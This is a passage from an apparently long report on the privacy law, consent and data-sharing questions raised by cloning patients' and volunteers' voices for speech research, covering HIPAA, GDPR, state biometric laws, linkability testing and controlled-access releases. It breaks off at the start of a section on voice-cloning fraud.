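Whether HIPAA applies to a recording depends on who holds it. Its Privacy Rule binds health insurers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and care providers that bill electronically, along with contractors who handle patient information for them. The rule usually doesn't cover a university laboratory that recruits its own participants and treats nobody. HIPAA probably never applied to the Canadian TORGO recordings, for example. The same sentences recorded at a US hospital appointment would be protected health information, and would stay protected for 50 years after the patient's death. That matters for people with ALS, whose recordings are often kept after they die.

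The rule lets a hospital freely share information that it has de-identified by either of two methods. The first, called Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 types of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, dates more exact than a year, "biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints", and any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

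The rule does not define a voice print. The term could mean only a stored template, such as a speaker embedding, or it could also include the recording, since anyone with free software can compute an embedding from it. This ambiguity matters less because the last item on the list covers unique characteristics, and a recognisable voice is plausibly one. A hospital that releases unaltered speech, or a faithful clone, under Safe Harbor is therefore taking a legal risk.

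The second route is Expert Determination. A qualified expert must conclude, and document, that the risk is "very small" that the expected recipient could identify anyone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. Wiepert and colleagues point to this route for unaltered clinical speech. The rule sets no numerical limit. The risk depends on the size of the search, so an expert would need to know who will receive the recordings and what other information they have. A clone that verification software matches to the patient needs the same assessment as the original recording.

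HIPAA also lets hospitals share a "limited data set", which can keep dates and some location details, for research under a signed agreement. This doesn't solve the problem for speech, because voice prints must be removed from a limited data set too.

### Consent, waivers and outside companies

If the recordings are still identifiable, a hospital generally needs each patient's signed authorisation to use them in research. An ethics board or privacy board can waive this if the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver and without the identifiable information, and if the risk to privacy is minimal. The board must see a plan to protect the identifiers and destroy them as soon as possible. A waiver is easier to justify for training a speech recogniser inside the hospital on old recordings than for publishing clones, because the voice is itself an identifier and researchers can't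 destroy it without destroying the clone.

Uploading a recording to a cloning company is a disclosure, even if the company returns only synthetic audio. If the hospital hires the company to de-identify recordings, it must first sign a business associate agreement, a contract that makes the company directly answerable under HIPAA. If the company receives the recordings for a research study, the patients' authorisation or the board's waiver has to cover that disclosure. The US health department does not require a business associate agreement merely because a disclosure is for research. An ordinary consumer account provides neither safeguard. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers avoids the disclosure but still needs a basis for using the patient information.

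A separate set of federal regulations, the Common Rule, protects people who take part in research. It applies to studies that most US agencies fund or conduct, and many universities extend it to other studies. A living person becomes a "human subject" if a researcher studies information gained by interacting with them, or if the researcher "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information" about them. A researcher who makes a recognisable clone from a patient's archived recording has arguably generated identifiable information about that patient, even if the two never meet.

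The Common Rule's test of identifiability is narrower than HIPAA's. A recording is identifiable only if the researcher can readily work out who the speaker is, so an unlabelled recording of a stranger may not qualify. Research on existing recordings can also be exempt. But federal agencies must review the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years in light of new technology, and voice matching is an obvious technology for them to consider. In the meantime, an ethics board should decide whether a study is exempt, because researchers who want the data are poorly placed to judge their own study.

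### State laws on voiceprints

Illinois has the most demanding biometric law in the United States, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which covers voiceprints as well as fingerprints and face scans. Before a private organisation collects a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It may not sell or otherwise profit from the voiceprint. People can sue without proving financial loss, for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional.

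The act doesn't define a voiceprint either, so courts have had to decide when software that analyses a voice creates one. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a federal court in Illinois let a customer pursue a claim that the chain's automated drive-through had taken his voiceprint while processing his order. In December 2025 an Illinois resident sued Fireflies.AI, which makes software that transcribes meetings and labels the speakers. She alleged it had analysed her voice although she had never signed up for the service.

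A case about face recognition suggests how a court might treat voice cloning. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled for Meta because the numbers the company computed from photographs of non-users could not identify anyone. Speaker verification embeddings exist to recognise people, so by the same reasoning they seem to count as voiceprints. The status of an embedding that a cloning model uses to reproduce a voice is less certain. It was not built for identification, but a court could find it capable of identifying the speaker if verification software can match the cloned voice to them.

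Much clinical work is exempt from Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which excludes "information captured from a patient in a health care setting" and information collected for treatment, payment or health care operations under HIPAA. In *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the second part of this exclusion can also cover information collected from hospital staff. The exclusion doesn't mention research, so a study that records volunteers at home can't rely on it. State bodies are exempt, and federal courts have exempted several private universities because they lend money to students and so count as financial institutions. Companies that receive the recordings usually aren't exempt, which may be why the Speech Accessibility Project doesn't recruit in Illinois.

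The project avoids Texas and Washington too. Texas requires notice and consent before anyone captures a voiceprint for a commercial purpose, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. In 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle several privacy claims, one of which concerned voiceprints. Washington's My Health My Data Act goes further than Illinois law in one respect, because its definition of biometric data expressly includes voice recordings from which software could extract an identifying template. The act exempts information that HIPAA protects and much regulated research on human subjects.

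The best-known lawsuit over cloned voices, *Lehrman v. Lovo*, relies on other laws. Two voice actors accuse a company of selling clones made from recordings they had supplied for other purposes. One, Paul Lehrman, alleges the buyer told him the recordings were for academic research only. In July 2025 a federal court in New York let the actors pursue claims under the state's laws on consumer protection and the commercial use of a person's voice, but dismissed most of their copyright claims. A laboratory that collects voice recordings for research and later passes them to a company could face similar complaints from its volunteers.

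### When the GDPR treats a voice as personal

The GDPR applies to universities and companies as well as hospitals. It covers information about an identifiable living person, so a recording is personal data if someone could work out who is speaking. If the speech reveals an illness, as dysarthric speech does, the recording is also health data, and Article 9 forbids processing it unless one of the article's exceptions applies.

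Article 9 also restricts biometric data, but only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. A plain recording is not automatically biometric data, because the definition requires "specific technical processing". A speaker embedding fits the definition better. Cloning a healthy volunteer's voice probably still falls outside Article 9, since nobody is trying to identify the volunteer. Running speaker verification on the cloned voice is harder to classify, because the software performs the kind of matching the article is about, even if the researchers only want a similarity score. These distinctions hardly matter for patients, whose speech is already health data.

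A clone can be personal data even though the person never said the words. Information does not have to be true to be personal, since the GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), describes a test for whether something inferred from a dataset depends on one individual. The holder compares what the dataset reveals with and without that person's records. Without the patient's reference clip there is no clone of the patient, so whatever a listener learns about the patient from the clone depends on that clip. By contrast, removing one speaker from the thousands behind a designed voice would normally change almost nothing.

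The remaining question is whether anyone could identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used". The chance does not have to be zero, but it has to be insignificant in practice, given the cost, the time, the available technology and the other information an attacker could get. Several points in the draft are awkward for people who share speech:

- Friends, neighbours, journalists and criminals can all count as possible identifiers if they might get access. A patient's sister does not need verification software.
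- A contract that forbids re-identification does not count as a legal prohibition. It can support technical protection but can't replace it, and many clinical collections depend heavily on signed agreements.
- The holder should not rely on recipients having no motive to identify anyone.
- The risk can grow after release. The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper and advises holders to reassess their data periodically.

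The draft also treats a whole dataset as personal if even one person in it remains identifiable, unless the holder handles the records separately. This standard is demanding for disguised speech because, as Dufour and colleagues found, changing the disguise changes who is most at risk of being identified. A laboratory therefore can't simply remove a few recognisable people and publish the rest.

### The hospital and the recipient may get different answers

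The same file can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The leading authority is *EDPS v SRB* (Case C-413/23 P), which the Court of Justice of the EU decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank to comment. It replaced their names with codes and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without first telling the people who wrote them. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, found that the Board should have told them.

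Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises the court's three main conclusions: a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, coded data is not always personal from the recipient's point of view, and the duty to inform people applies when the organisation collects their data. The comments were personal data for the SRB when it collected them, so it had to name the recipients whether or not Deloitte could identify the people who commented.

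Suppose a German hospital converts its patients' recordings to donor voices, keeps the originals, and sends the converted files to a university under code numbers. The files are still personal data for the hospital, but they may be anonymous for the university if it decides for itself how to use them and has no realistic way to trace the speakers. The EDPB uses a similar example of a hospital and an independent research institute. When the hospital records patients, it must still tell them who will receive the recordings.

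Under the draft guidelines, recordings that are personal data for the hospital are also personal data for a cloning company that works on the hospital's instructions, even if the company could never identify a patient itself. The hospital needs a data processing contract with the company, and if the company is outside the EU, the GDPR's rules on international transfers apply.

The ruling is more helpful for converted speech than for clones. Deloitte received written comments and codes, which gave it little to use in searching for the people behind them. Anyone who receives a faithful clone of a patient's voice can try to identify the patient without the hospital's key, by comparing the clone with named recordings online.

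Public release removes most of the benefit, because the holder then has to consider what anyone who downloads the files might do with them. The draft also warns that if an organisation is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who may be able to identify the people in it, the data becomes personal for the organisation too. A university that plans to share its converted recordings with a company holding millions of named voices therefore has to consider whether the company could identify the speakers, as well as whether the university could.

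### Making the clone counts as processing

The GDPR covers the production of synthetic speech even if the finished audio is anonymous. Computing an embedding from a patient's recording, generating speech from it and checking the result are all operations on personal data. According to the EDPB, anonymisation needs its own legal basis, plus an Article 9 exception if the data is sensitive. The original basis can carry over if anonymising is part of the same activity and serves the same purpose. A hospital that recorded patients to treat them, and later wants to clone their voices to train a speech recogniser, has changed the purpose and probably can't rely on the original basis.

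Under the GDPR, reusing data for scientific research also counts as compatible with the original purpose if the researchers apply safeguards such as coding or minimising the data. Article 9 allows research on sensitive data without explicit consent if EU or national law provides for it. National laws differ, so a study may be lawful without consent in one country and not in another. Draft guidelines from April 2026 do not resolve this, because they leave out national and other EU rules on research and on health and biometric data (Inside Privacy, *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research*, 2026). They do accept broad consent, with safeguards, where researchers can't yet specify every future use (*The EU sets 6 criteria to decide what data use counts as scientific research*).

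Researchers must also tell people that they will process their data to make it anonymous, and must not call the result "anonymous" or "de-identified" if someone could still be identified from it. This is an easy mistake in speech research because, as *The VoicePrivacy 2022 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2022) notes, engineers use "anonymization" for the goal of hiding the speaker, whereas lawyers use it only once that goal is reached. A laboratory can run anonymisation software on a recording and still have personal data.

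### The definition may change, but it has not yet

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package. Information would not have become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify someone. It would have become personal only for the recipient, according to part of the wording quoted in a Council of the EU (2026) document with member states' comments. The university in the example above could then have ignored what the company might do.

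EU data protection authorities objected to the new definition of personal data, and member states removed it from a draft in February 2026. A September compromise left the general definition unchanged but specified that coded data is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*).

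The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the existing definition and added wording on coded data. The European Parliament had not settled its own position by then, and negotiations between the institutions can't begin until it does. In mid-November, the topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site Netzpolitik still described the GDPR changes as planned. Researchers therefore have to work with the current definition and the court's reading of it.

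### Testing a disguise against the legal criteria

Even a good equal error rate (EER) does not establish whether privacy law still applies to synthetic speech. EU guidance from 2014 identified three risks that anonymous data should avoid: someone might single out one person's record, link two records about the same person, or infer something about an individual. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* criticises the EER for measuring none of them. It describes a framework, presented by Vauquier and colleagues at Interspeech 2025, that tests for singling out and linkability. Their results indicated more remaining risk than the EER had suggested.

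Dufour and colleagues set out how the linkability test works. An attacker has a disguised recording x from one person and a list of named people, including that person. The attack succeeds if the right person's known recordings score higher than everyone else's:

s(x, right person) > the highest s(x, any other person)

Here s is cosine similarity, and linkability is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose each other person on the list independently has a 1% chance of outscoring the right one. With 20 others, the attacker succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). With 200 others, the figure is about 13%. The verifier's equal error rate (EER) would be the same in both cases because it does not depend on the length of the list.

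This is closer to the legal test, because an evaluator can choose a list that matches what a real recipient might know. Dufour and colleagues used 11 list lengths. They could not test singling out because no software for it was available. The framework also predates the EDPB's 2026 draft, which reformulates the criteria as No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Under the draft, data that meets all three is safely anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs further analysis. The first requires that no combination of values in the data be unique to one person. Nearly every speech collection would probably fail it, because no two people produce identical recordings. The holder would then have to show that nobody could use that uniqueness to single out a speaker.

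No court or regulator has set a passing score for linkability or any other measure of voice privacy. A low linkability score in a test against realistic lists of people is good evidence for a lawyer or an ethics board to consider, but it does not by itself make the data anonymous.

### Likely answers for each kind of synthetic speech

In the HIPAA column, we assume that any patient recording or transcript came from a US care provider, insurer or contractor that HIPAA covers. The second to fifth rows are about the finished audio.

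| Activity or material | HIPAA | GDPR | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing a patient's recording to make synthetic speech | Applies | Applies if the patient is identifiable | Settled |
| Clone of a patient saying new sentences | Probably still protected | Probably personal data, and health data if the illness is audible | Interpretation, with strong arguments behind it |
| Patient's recording converted to another voice | Protected until the hospital removes spoken identifiers and meets one of the two de-identification routes | Personal for a hospital that keeps the originals; possibly anonymous for an independent recipient | The principle is settled; the result for a given dataset depends on testing |
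| Clone of a volunteer in an invented consultation | Does not apply | The volunteer's personal data; probably not health data if the fiction is clear | HIPAA settled; the health-data question is interpretation |
| Designed voice reading an invented script | Does not apply | Probably does not apply, unless the voice reproduces a real speaker | HIPAA settled; GDPR is interpretation |
| Any voice reading a real consultation | Applies until the hospital de-identifies the text | Applies if the words could identify the patient | Settled |

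## What should speakers agree to, and what may then be released?

Speakers should decide separately whether researchers may record them, clone their voice, use the clone to generate new speech, send their voice data to an outside company, publish the audio and let other people reuse it. Researchers can then release only what the speakers agreed to, which may be text and code but no audio. The law sometimes allows research on recordings without the speaker's consent, but the speaker might still object to being cloned.

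### Six permissions behind one signature

One signature on a consent form can cover several quite different decisions:

| Permission | What the speaker needs to know |
|---|---|
| Recording | What the researchers will ask them to say, who will hear it and how long the laboratory will keep it |
| Cloning | That software will be able to produce any sentence in their voice |
| New speech | What the clone will talk about, and whether it will speak as them or as an invented patient |
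| Upload to a company | Which company receives the recording, how long it keeps it and whether it trains models on it |
| Publication | Whether the researchers will publish the recording, the clone or both, and that they can't recall public files |
| Reuse | Who else may use the audio, whether they may make money from it and whether they may clone it again |

A person can reasonably agree to some uses of their cloned voice and refuse others. Someone with ALS might want a clone for their own speaking device but not want it used as the voice of an invented patient in a training dataset.

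Publishing a recording makes it possible for anyone to clone the speaker's voice, even if the licence forbids it. Speakers therefore need to hear about cloning before they agree to the publication of an ordinary recording, even if the researchers don't plan to clone anyone.

The French laboratory Kyutai (2025) explains most of this to people who donate short recordings to its Unmute project. Donors allow Kyutai to use their voices in research on voice replicas, store speaker embeddings, and publish the recordings under an open licence for commercial and non-commercial use. Kyutai warns that someone could use a donor's voice to generate speech the donor did not authorise, and advises people who would mind harmful uses not to take part. But submitting a clip grants all these permissions at once, so a donor can't help with the research without also allowing publication.

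Kyutai also asks donors to leave out their names, addresses and sensitive personal information. A patient with audible dysarthria can't fully comply, because the voice itself reveals the illness.

### When speakers agree to cloning but not to publication

Stolte and Fetzer generated the German counselling conversations about HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. Their speakers agreed to be recorded and explicitly agreed to be cloned, but did not agree to public distribution. Stolte and Fetzer withheld the recordings, and also withheld the clones because they were "almost identical to the original voice".

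This was a sound decision. If a refusal covered only the original recordings, researchers could get around it by publishing a clone. The clones could also embarrass the speakers more than ordinary recordings would. The invented patients discuss their partners, sexual practices and possible exposure to HIV, and a clone can say these things in conversations that the volunteer has never seen. Stolte and Fetzer generated each turn separately, so they could also swap the two voices and make the volunteer who had played the doctor speak as the patient.

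They released their software, 452 written dialogues, the matching medical records for 401 of those dialogues, and corrected transcripts of 28 scripts that people had acted out. The transcripts can be public because the words are invented and reveal nothing about the people who spoke them. Anyone who wants audio can generate it with Qwen3-TTS in their own voice.

The missing audio makes little difference to researchers whose software works from text. Stolte and Fetzer trained a language model on 51 of the dialogues to fill in a medical history form, then tested it on the 28 transcripts. It filled in 64.8% of the fields correctly, up from 52.5% before training. Speech researchers lose more, because laboratories that recreate the audio will each use different voices, making their results harder to compare. A laboratory that doesn't use its own staff's voices will also need to recruit speakers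 and ask for their consent.

### How other projects handled consent

Dange and colleagues, who cloned the voices of 26 people with tongue cancer, obtained written consent that specifically covered recording, cloning and the use of the clones for research and clinical communication. They ran an open model on a hospital computer, so no audio went to an outside company. They have not made the voice data public.

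Their paper also shows how much a hospital has to settle after the patient signs. The team removed patients' identifiers but labelled each file with a medical record number, which the hospital can presumably link back to the patient. The patients also introduced themselves and talked about their work, families and illness, so the audio itself could identify them. They could withdraw consent for future use of their recordings and clones, but the hospital had no formal rules yet on long-term storage, access, deletion or export. Export matters because a clone is of little use to patients until it leaves the hospital's computer, perhaps on a memory stick or in an app on their phone.

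The patients agreed to cloning before they had heard their clones. At their first follow-up after surgery, they listened to them and filled in a questionnaire. They gave an average of 4.5 out of 5 for whether the voice was recognisably theirs, but their individual scores for emotional acceptance, which covered comfort and distress, average only about 2.5. The researchers had not validated the questionnaire, and the surgery itself may have affected the answers. Even so, people can't be sure how they will feel about a clone until they hear it, so it makes sense to ask for their consent again afterwards.

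In a French teaching trial, the cloned speaker was one of the researchers. *Voice Cloning Using AI vs Traditional Audio Recording for Prerecorded Courses* (Gavoille, Subtil and Nourredine, 2026) compared Gavoille's own recordings of lectures with the same lectures in his cloned voice. Medical students' test scores did not differ significantly, and cloning cut production time per video from 35 minutes to 22.5.

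Gavoille used his own account with ElevenLabs, which checked that the voice was his before cloning it. The company keeps raw voice data for up to three years after the last interaction, but he could ask it to delete the data at any time. He and his colleagues published samples of the recorded and cloned audio with their paper.

These arrangements suit a researcher who clones himself, but they would give a patient less control. If a laboratory uploaded a patient's voice in January 2027 and last used the service in December 2028, the company could keep the recording until December 2031. The laboratory would hold the account, so the patient might have to rely on its staff to get the recording deleted. An identity check can confirm that the right person is speaking, but not that they understand what the clone will say or who will hear it.

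Listeners may also object. In one study, students had agreed to take part, but the researchers told them only afterwards that it was about the audio. One student who recognised the voice as AI-generated was strongly displeased.

*Afrispeech-Dialog* (Sanni, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2025) took a more open approach with 50 simulated conversations in African-accented English, some of them medical. Speakers gave consent aloud at the start of each recording, and the team removed identifying details from that part. Spoken consent keeps evidence of the agreement with the audio and could also help patients who find writing difficult.

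The people who played patients worked from cards describing an invented person's illness, so they did not have to disclose their own medical history. Contributors and transcribers earned $10 to $20 an hour. The team published the collection under a Creative Commons licence that lets others adapt and share it for non-commercial purposes. The licence makes the recordings useful to other researchers, but it also means the team can't control who obtains the speakers' voices.

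### Why withdrawal is hard

Withdrawal is easiest while all the files are still in one laboratory. Even then, staff have to find and delete the speaker embedding, any audio tokens, the clones and the backups, as well as the reference clip. One short clip can become hours of cloned speech, so researchers need to record which clones came from which person to honour a deletion request.

A trained model is harder to deal with because it contains no separate file for each speaker, and every recording may have slightly changed many of the numbers that make it up. The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model without that person's data. A laboratory can do this with a small recogniser that it fine-tuned on 15 hours of speech, but it would be far more expensive for a model trained on millions of hours. Retraining also would not change copies that other people had already downloaded.

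Once the audio is public, the researchers can usually remove it only from their own collection. Kyutai tells donors that if they withdraw, it will try to remove their data from its internal databases and from any release not yet published. Common Voice, the public collection of donated speech, keeps a list of people who download its data so that it can act on deletion requests, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *mozilla common voice dataset* page. The project can contact the people on that list, but they may have passed the files on to others who aren't on it.

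Speakers should know about these limits before they agree. A consent form could state, for example, that the laboratory will delete their recording and all clones if they withdraw before 1 March, when it plans to publish. If they withdraw later, it will leave their voice out of later versions but can't retrieve copies that other people hold. Saying only that speakers may withdraw at any time would suggest that the laboratory can undo the publication.

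### Did Common Voice donors agree to cloning?

The SIMAX team took the voices of its simulated patients from Common Voice. In 2019 Mozilla released the project's first multi-language dataset, with about 1,400 hours of speech from more than 42,000 people. Mozilla released it under CC0, a Creative Commons tool that places material in the public domain, so copyright doesn't restrict how anyone uses it. More than a million people contributed to Common Voice in its first eight years, according to the Mozilla Foundation.

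There are good reasons to think donors accepted a wide range of uses. CC0 makes no exception for synthetic speech, and Mozilla Common Voice lists text-to-speech tools for Divehi, the language of the Maldives, among the projects built with its data. For some languages, the collection may be the best or only material for building a synthetic voice, which blind people need to use a computer.

But many donors probably didn't expect anyone to copy their individual voice. Volunteers debated this in *Explicitly forbidding/limiting TTS usage?*, a discussion on Mozilla's forum that seems to date from early 2023, soon after Microsoft presented VALL-E. One volunteer, who had persuaded hundreds of people to take part, said donating had seemed safe when he started because making a synthetic voice then required a studio and hours of speech. His family and friends, mostly women, now had hours of recordings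 in the collection, and he feared people would use their voices for talking sex robots or animated pornography.

Another volunteer replied that many donors wanted to give their voices to the public domain, and distinguished cloning one person's voice from building a general synthetic voice out of many people's speech. The worried volunteer agreed that only cloning concerned him. A third participant proposed a data trust, an organisation that would manage the recordings according to the donors' wishes. Donors could then allow their recordings to be used for speech recognition, speech synthesis or both.

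The terms for users at that time did include one safeguard, a rule against trying to determine who the speakers are, which Mozilla quoted in a reply in *Speaker IDs for Speaker Identification Model*. The worried volunteer suggested extending the rule to forbid cloning individual voices. Mozilla closed his request, explaining that nobody can add restrictions to a Creative Commons licence. The volunteer pointed out that the rule against identifying speakers was already such a restriction.

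Access has become stricter. Since October 2025, the Mozilla Foundation has offered the Common Voice datasets only through its Mozilla Data Collective, where users need an account. Under the foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective Terms of Service* (2025), users may not try to identify contributors, and may not host a dataset elsewhere unless its licence allows this. Companies and researchers who downloaded earlier versions still have them, and Mozilla can't cancel the CC0 terms that came with those copies.

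CC0 is therefore good evidence that donors allowed reuse, but weak evidence that someone who read out sentences in 2019 knowingly agreed to play a patient. It also doesn't settle privacy law questions, because it mainly deals with copyright. A project that needs voices for invented consultations can avoid the problem by recruiting volunteers and telling them what their clones will say.

### Patients recorded before cloning was practical

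The question is harder for patients because researchers often can't replace them with new volunteers. TORGO's speakers, for example, made their recordings more than a decade before VALL-E. A consent form from that time could have allowed future research in general but could hardly have explained zero-shot cloning.

Cloning these speakers' voices arguably serves the purpose of the recordings. The speakers gave their time to research on dysarthric speech, and clones of their voices have made a recogniser more accurate for people with cerebral palsy who were not in TORGO. Some speakers may have died or become impossible to trace, and ruling out every new method would waste recordings that took patients great effort to make.

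Agreeing to read a researcher's sentences does not mean agreeing to let others choose what your voice says for years afterwards. A recognisable clone would also reveal the speaker's diagnosis, and speakers' views can change as the technology does.

If the original consent was broad and an ethics board approves, researchers have a fairly strong case for generating clones inside a laboratory, training a recogniser on them and then deleting them. The case for publishing the clones is much weaker, because the speakers would bear a permanent risk they never had a chance to consider. If the laboratory can still reach the speakers, it should ask for their consent.

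### What physicians said about recording consultations

A consultation has at least two speakers, and the doctor may also have reservations about being recorded. In *AI Consent Futures*, Wilcox (2023) summarises a study in which she and two colleagues asked 16 US physicians in primary care, urgent care and emergency medicine about recording consultations to train and run an AI assistant that helps write medical notes. Discussing an imagined consent process for such an assistant helped the physicians think through what could go wrong.

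The physicians saw some benefits. A recording could help patients remember advice, and it would preserve their own words instead of the doctor's interpretation. But several of their concerns also apply to collecting voices for cloning:

- Patients might withhold important information, and doctors might speak more guardedly or add disclaimers. This could damage trust, especially in communities that have suffered discrimination.
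- Recordings could become evidence in legal cases, and could capture other people who happened to be in the room.
- Insurers or other companies might gain access. Some subjects, such as violence by a partner, can be unsafe to document at all.
- Explaining the system and answering questions about it would take time away from the consultation.

The study was about recording, not cloning, and its small sample shows the range of physicians' concerns but not how common they are. Still, it suggests that clinics shouldn't add consent for cloning to the form on which patients accept an AI note-taker. A patient seeking immediate help is in a poor position to consider what strangers might do with their voice years later. Researchers can ask after the appointment, make clear that refusing won't affect treatment, and get the doctor's agreement too.

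### Impaired capacity, proxies and death

The physicians told Wilcox and her colleagues that it can be hard to judge whether a patient is able to consent, and that involving a proxy, who decides for the patient, can complicate matters further. They also thought following the legal procedure might not be enough to make the decision truly about the patient.

A person with dysarthria may be fully able to decide about cloning even if strangers can barely understand them, so staff should not mistake slurred speech for impaired judgement. Such patients need time and a way to communicate rather than a proxy. Aphasia affects language itself, so a patient may need simpler wording, pictures or a demonstration of a cloned voice. A patient with Alzheimer's disease may understand the request in the first year of a study but not in the third. Researchers can ask early what the patient would want later,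 and stop if the patient seems distressed or objects.

A relative's opinion is not always a good substitute for the patient's. In the tongue cancer study by Dange and colleagues, family members and carers rated the clones about half a point higher than the patients did on naturalness, similarity, emotional acceptance and willingness to use them. No one in the study had to make decisions for a patient, and the gap may have had several causes. But the gap is a reason to ask what the patient would have wanted, not only whether the family likes the voice.

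A proxy has a better case for approving a clone's use in a speaking device than its publication, because the device can help the patient directly and the family can stop using it. Publication mainly helps other people, and nobody can reverse it. If the patient never expressed a view, it seems reasonable to allow the device and refuse publication.

Research on voice cloning offers little guidance on what should happen to a clone after the speaker dies. Privacy laws differ, since HIPAA's protection continues after death and the GDPR's does not. People with ALS may record their voices knowing that the clone will probably outlive them. Their consent forms should ask whether the hospital should delete the clone after they die, give it to a named relative or keep it for research. Relatives may disagree about whether they want to hear it, which is another reason to ask the patient first.

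### From open files to controlled access

Researchers who have permission to share voices still have to decide what to release and to whom. Bridge2AI-Voice, a US-funded collection of patients' voices from five sites in the United States and Canada, sets different access conditions for different material. Its first release on PhysioNet, a website for sharing medical data, came in February 2025 and covered 306 people, according to PhysioNet's *New Dataset* (2025). Researchers received measurements such as spectrograms, which show how strong each frequency is at each moment, but no recordings.

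The original audio came later and with stricter conditions. Researchers could request it under controlled access from September 2025 (PhysioNet, *Bridge2AI Raw Audio Data Access*, 2025). By March 2026 they had to apply to an access committee and get their institution to sign off (PhysioNet, *Raw Audio Data Access for Bridge2AI Voice Adult Cohort is via Synapse*, 2026). The same process applies to children's recordings, and even the measurements from those recordings may be used only for non-commercial research (PhysioNet, *Raw Audio Data Access for Bridge2AI Voice Pediatric Cohort is via Synapse*, 2026).

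*Bridge2AI-Voice* (Bensoussan, Sigaras and colleagues, 2026) describes the current adult release, which covers 1,370 people and 189.7 hours of audio. The team leaves out speaker embeddings because they identify people too well. It also withholds transcripts and spectrograms for about 25 hours of recordings in which participants spoke freely, since these need further review. For those recordings, researchers get only measurements such as pitch and loudness.

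Releasing spectrograms instead of audio reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because software can turn a spectrogram back into approximate speech. The team dropped every second frame of the spectrograms to make speakers harder to identify. But each frame covers 25 milliseconds and the remaining frames are 20 milliseconds apart, so they still cover the whole recording. Some information about the voice probably survives, which may be why users still need an approved account and a signed agreement.

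The access agreement for an earlier version of the Bridge2AI Voice dataset forbids users from identifying participants or sharing the data outside their research team without authorisation. Users must report breaches and destroy the data if the provider asks. These terms make withdrawal more realistic than under an open licence, although users may keep copies where the law, an audit or the integrity of a study requires it.

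The project has already had to remove data. The second major version of the data dropped the spectrograms of free speech. The current version omits 19 participants who were in the previous one, for reasons that include changes in consent, eligibility and recording quality. Participants keep the same code number across versions, so anyone with both versions can see which 19 codes are missing, and still has those participants' data unless they delete the older version.

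These are the main options, starting with the most open:

| What researchers release | Who can get it | What happens if a speaker withdraws | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings under an open licence | Anyone | Copies stay in circulation | Kyutai |
| Invented text and code, without audio | Anyone | No voice to recall | Stolte and Fetzer |
| Measurements of the voice | Approved users who sign an agreement | The provider can demand deletion | Bensoussan and colleagues |
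| Original audio | Researchers whom a committee approves | The provider can demand deletion if the agreement says so | Bridge2AI-Voice's raw recordings |
| No voice data | The hospital's own team | The hospital can delete its files | Dange and colleagues |

A faithful clone of a patient's voice should have the same access restrictions as the original audio. Anyone who has the clone can compute a speaker embedding from it, and Bensoussan and colleagues consider embeddings too revealing to share even with users who have signed an agreement. A hospital that can't share the audio at all may still be able to test outside researchers' software on it and return only the scores.

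### When a designed voice avoids the problem

A designed voice is often the simplest choice when the script is invented and the research doesn't depend on any real person's speech. No volunteer then has to let their voice describe symptoms they never had, and researchers can publish the audio without the risk that a speaker will later withdraw.

Stolte and Fetzer could probably have released audio if they had used designed voices, which Qwen3-TTS can also generate. Their dialogues average 40 turns, so each character would have needed to sound the same throughout. One way to do this is to design a voice once, save a short clip and use it as the reference for every line. The result is technically a clone, but of a synthetic voice. Researchers would still need to check that the voice doesn't closely match a real person's.

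Designed voices are less useful for research on how an illness sounds. A model can produce slurred speech, but without patients' recordings nobody can tell whether the slurring resembles that of people with ALS. Researchers who need patients' real speech, or the words of a real consultation, still need the patient's permission or another legal basis, and they have to limit access to what that permission or legal basis allows.

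## How are cloned voices used to deceive patients and health services?

The best-documented use of cloned voices is in fake advertisements, where a real doctor appears to recommend a product they never endorsed. Callers have also reportedly copied a familiar voice to ask for money for a medical emergency. The evidence that cloned voices are used to deceive hospitals, insurers and clinics consists mostly of warnings.

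A cloned voice helps a fraudster only if the listener, whether a person or software, can recognise the real one. Patients may know their specialist's voice from appointments or online videos, but someone on a large hospital's IT help desk has probably never spoken to most of the staff who call.

| Who is impersonated | Who is deceived | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor | Patients and the public | Many named cases, with little detail on how the makers produced the voice |
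| A member of staff | The hospital's other staff | An official account of fraudulent calls, with cloned voices mentioned as a possibility |
| A patient | An insurer or clinic | A journalist's test on a benefits agency, and warnings about insurance fraud |
| A relative or friend | Someone asked to pay for urgent care | A reported case in Kolkata, and fraud totals that don't separate out voice cloning |

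### Doctors who appear to recommend a product

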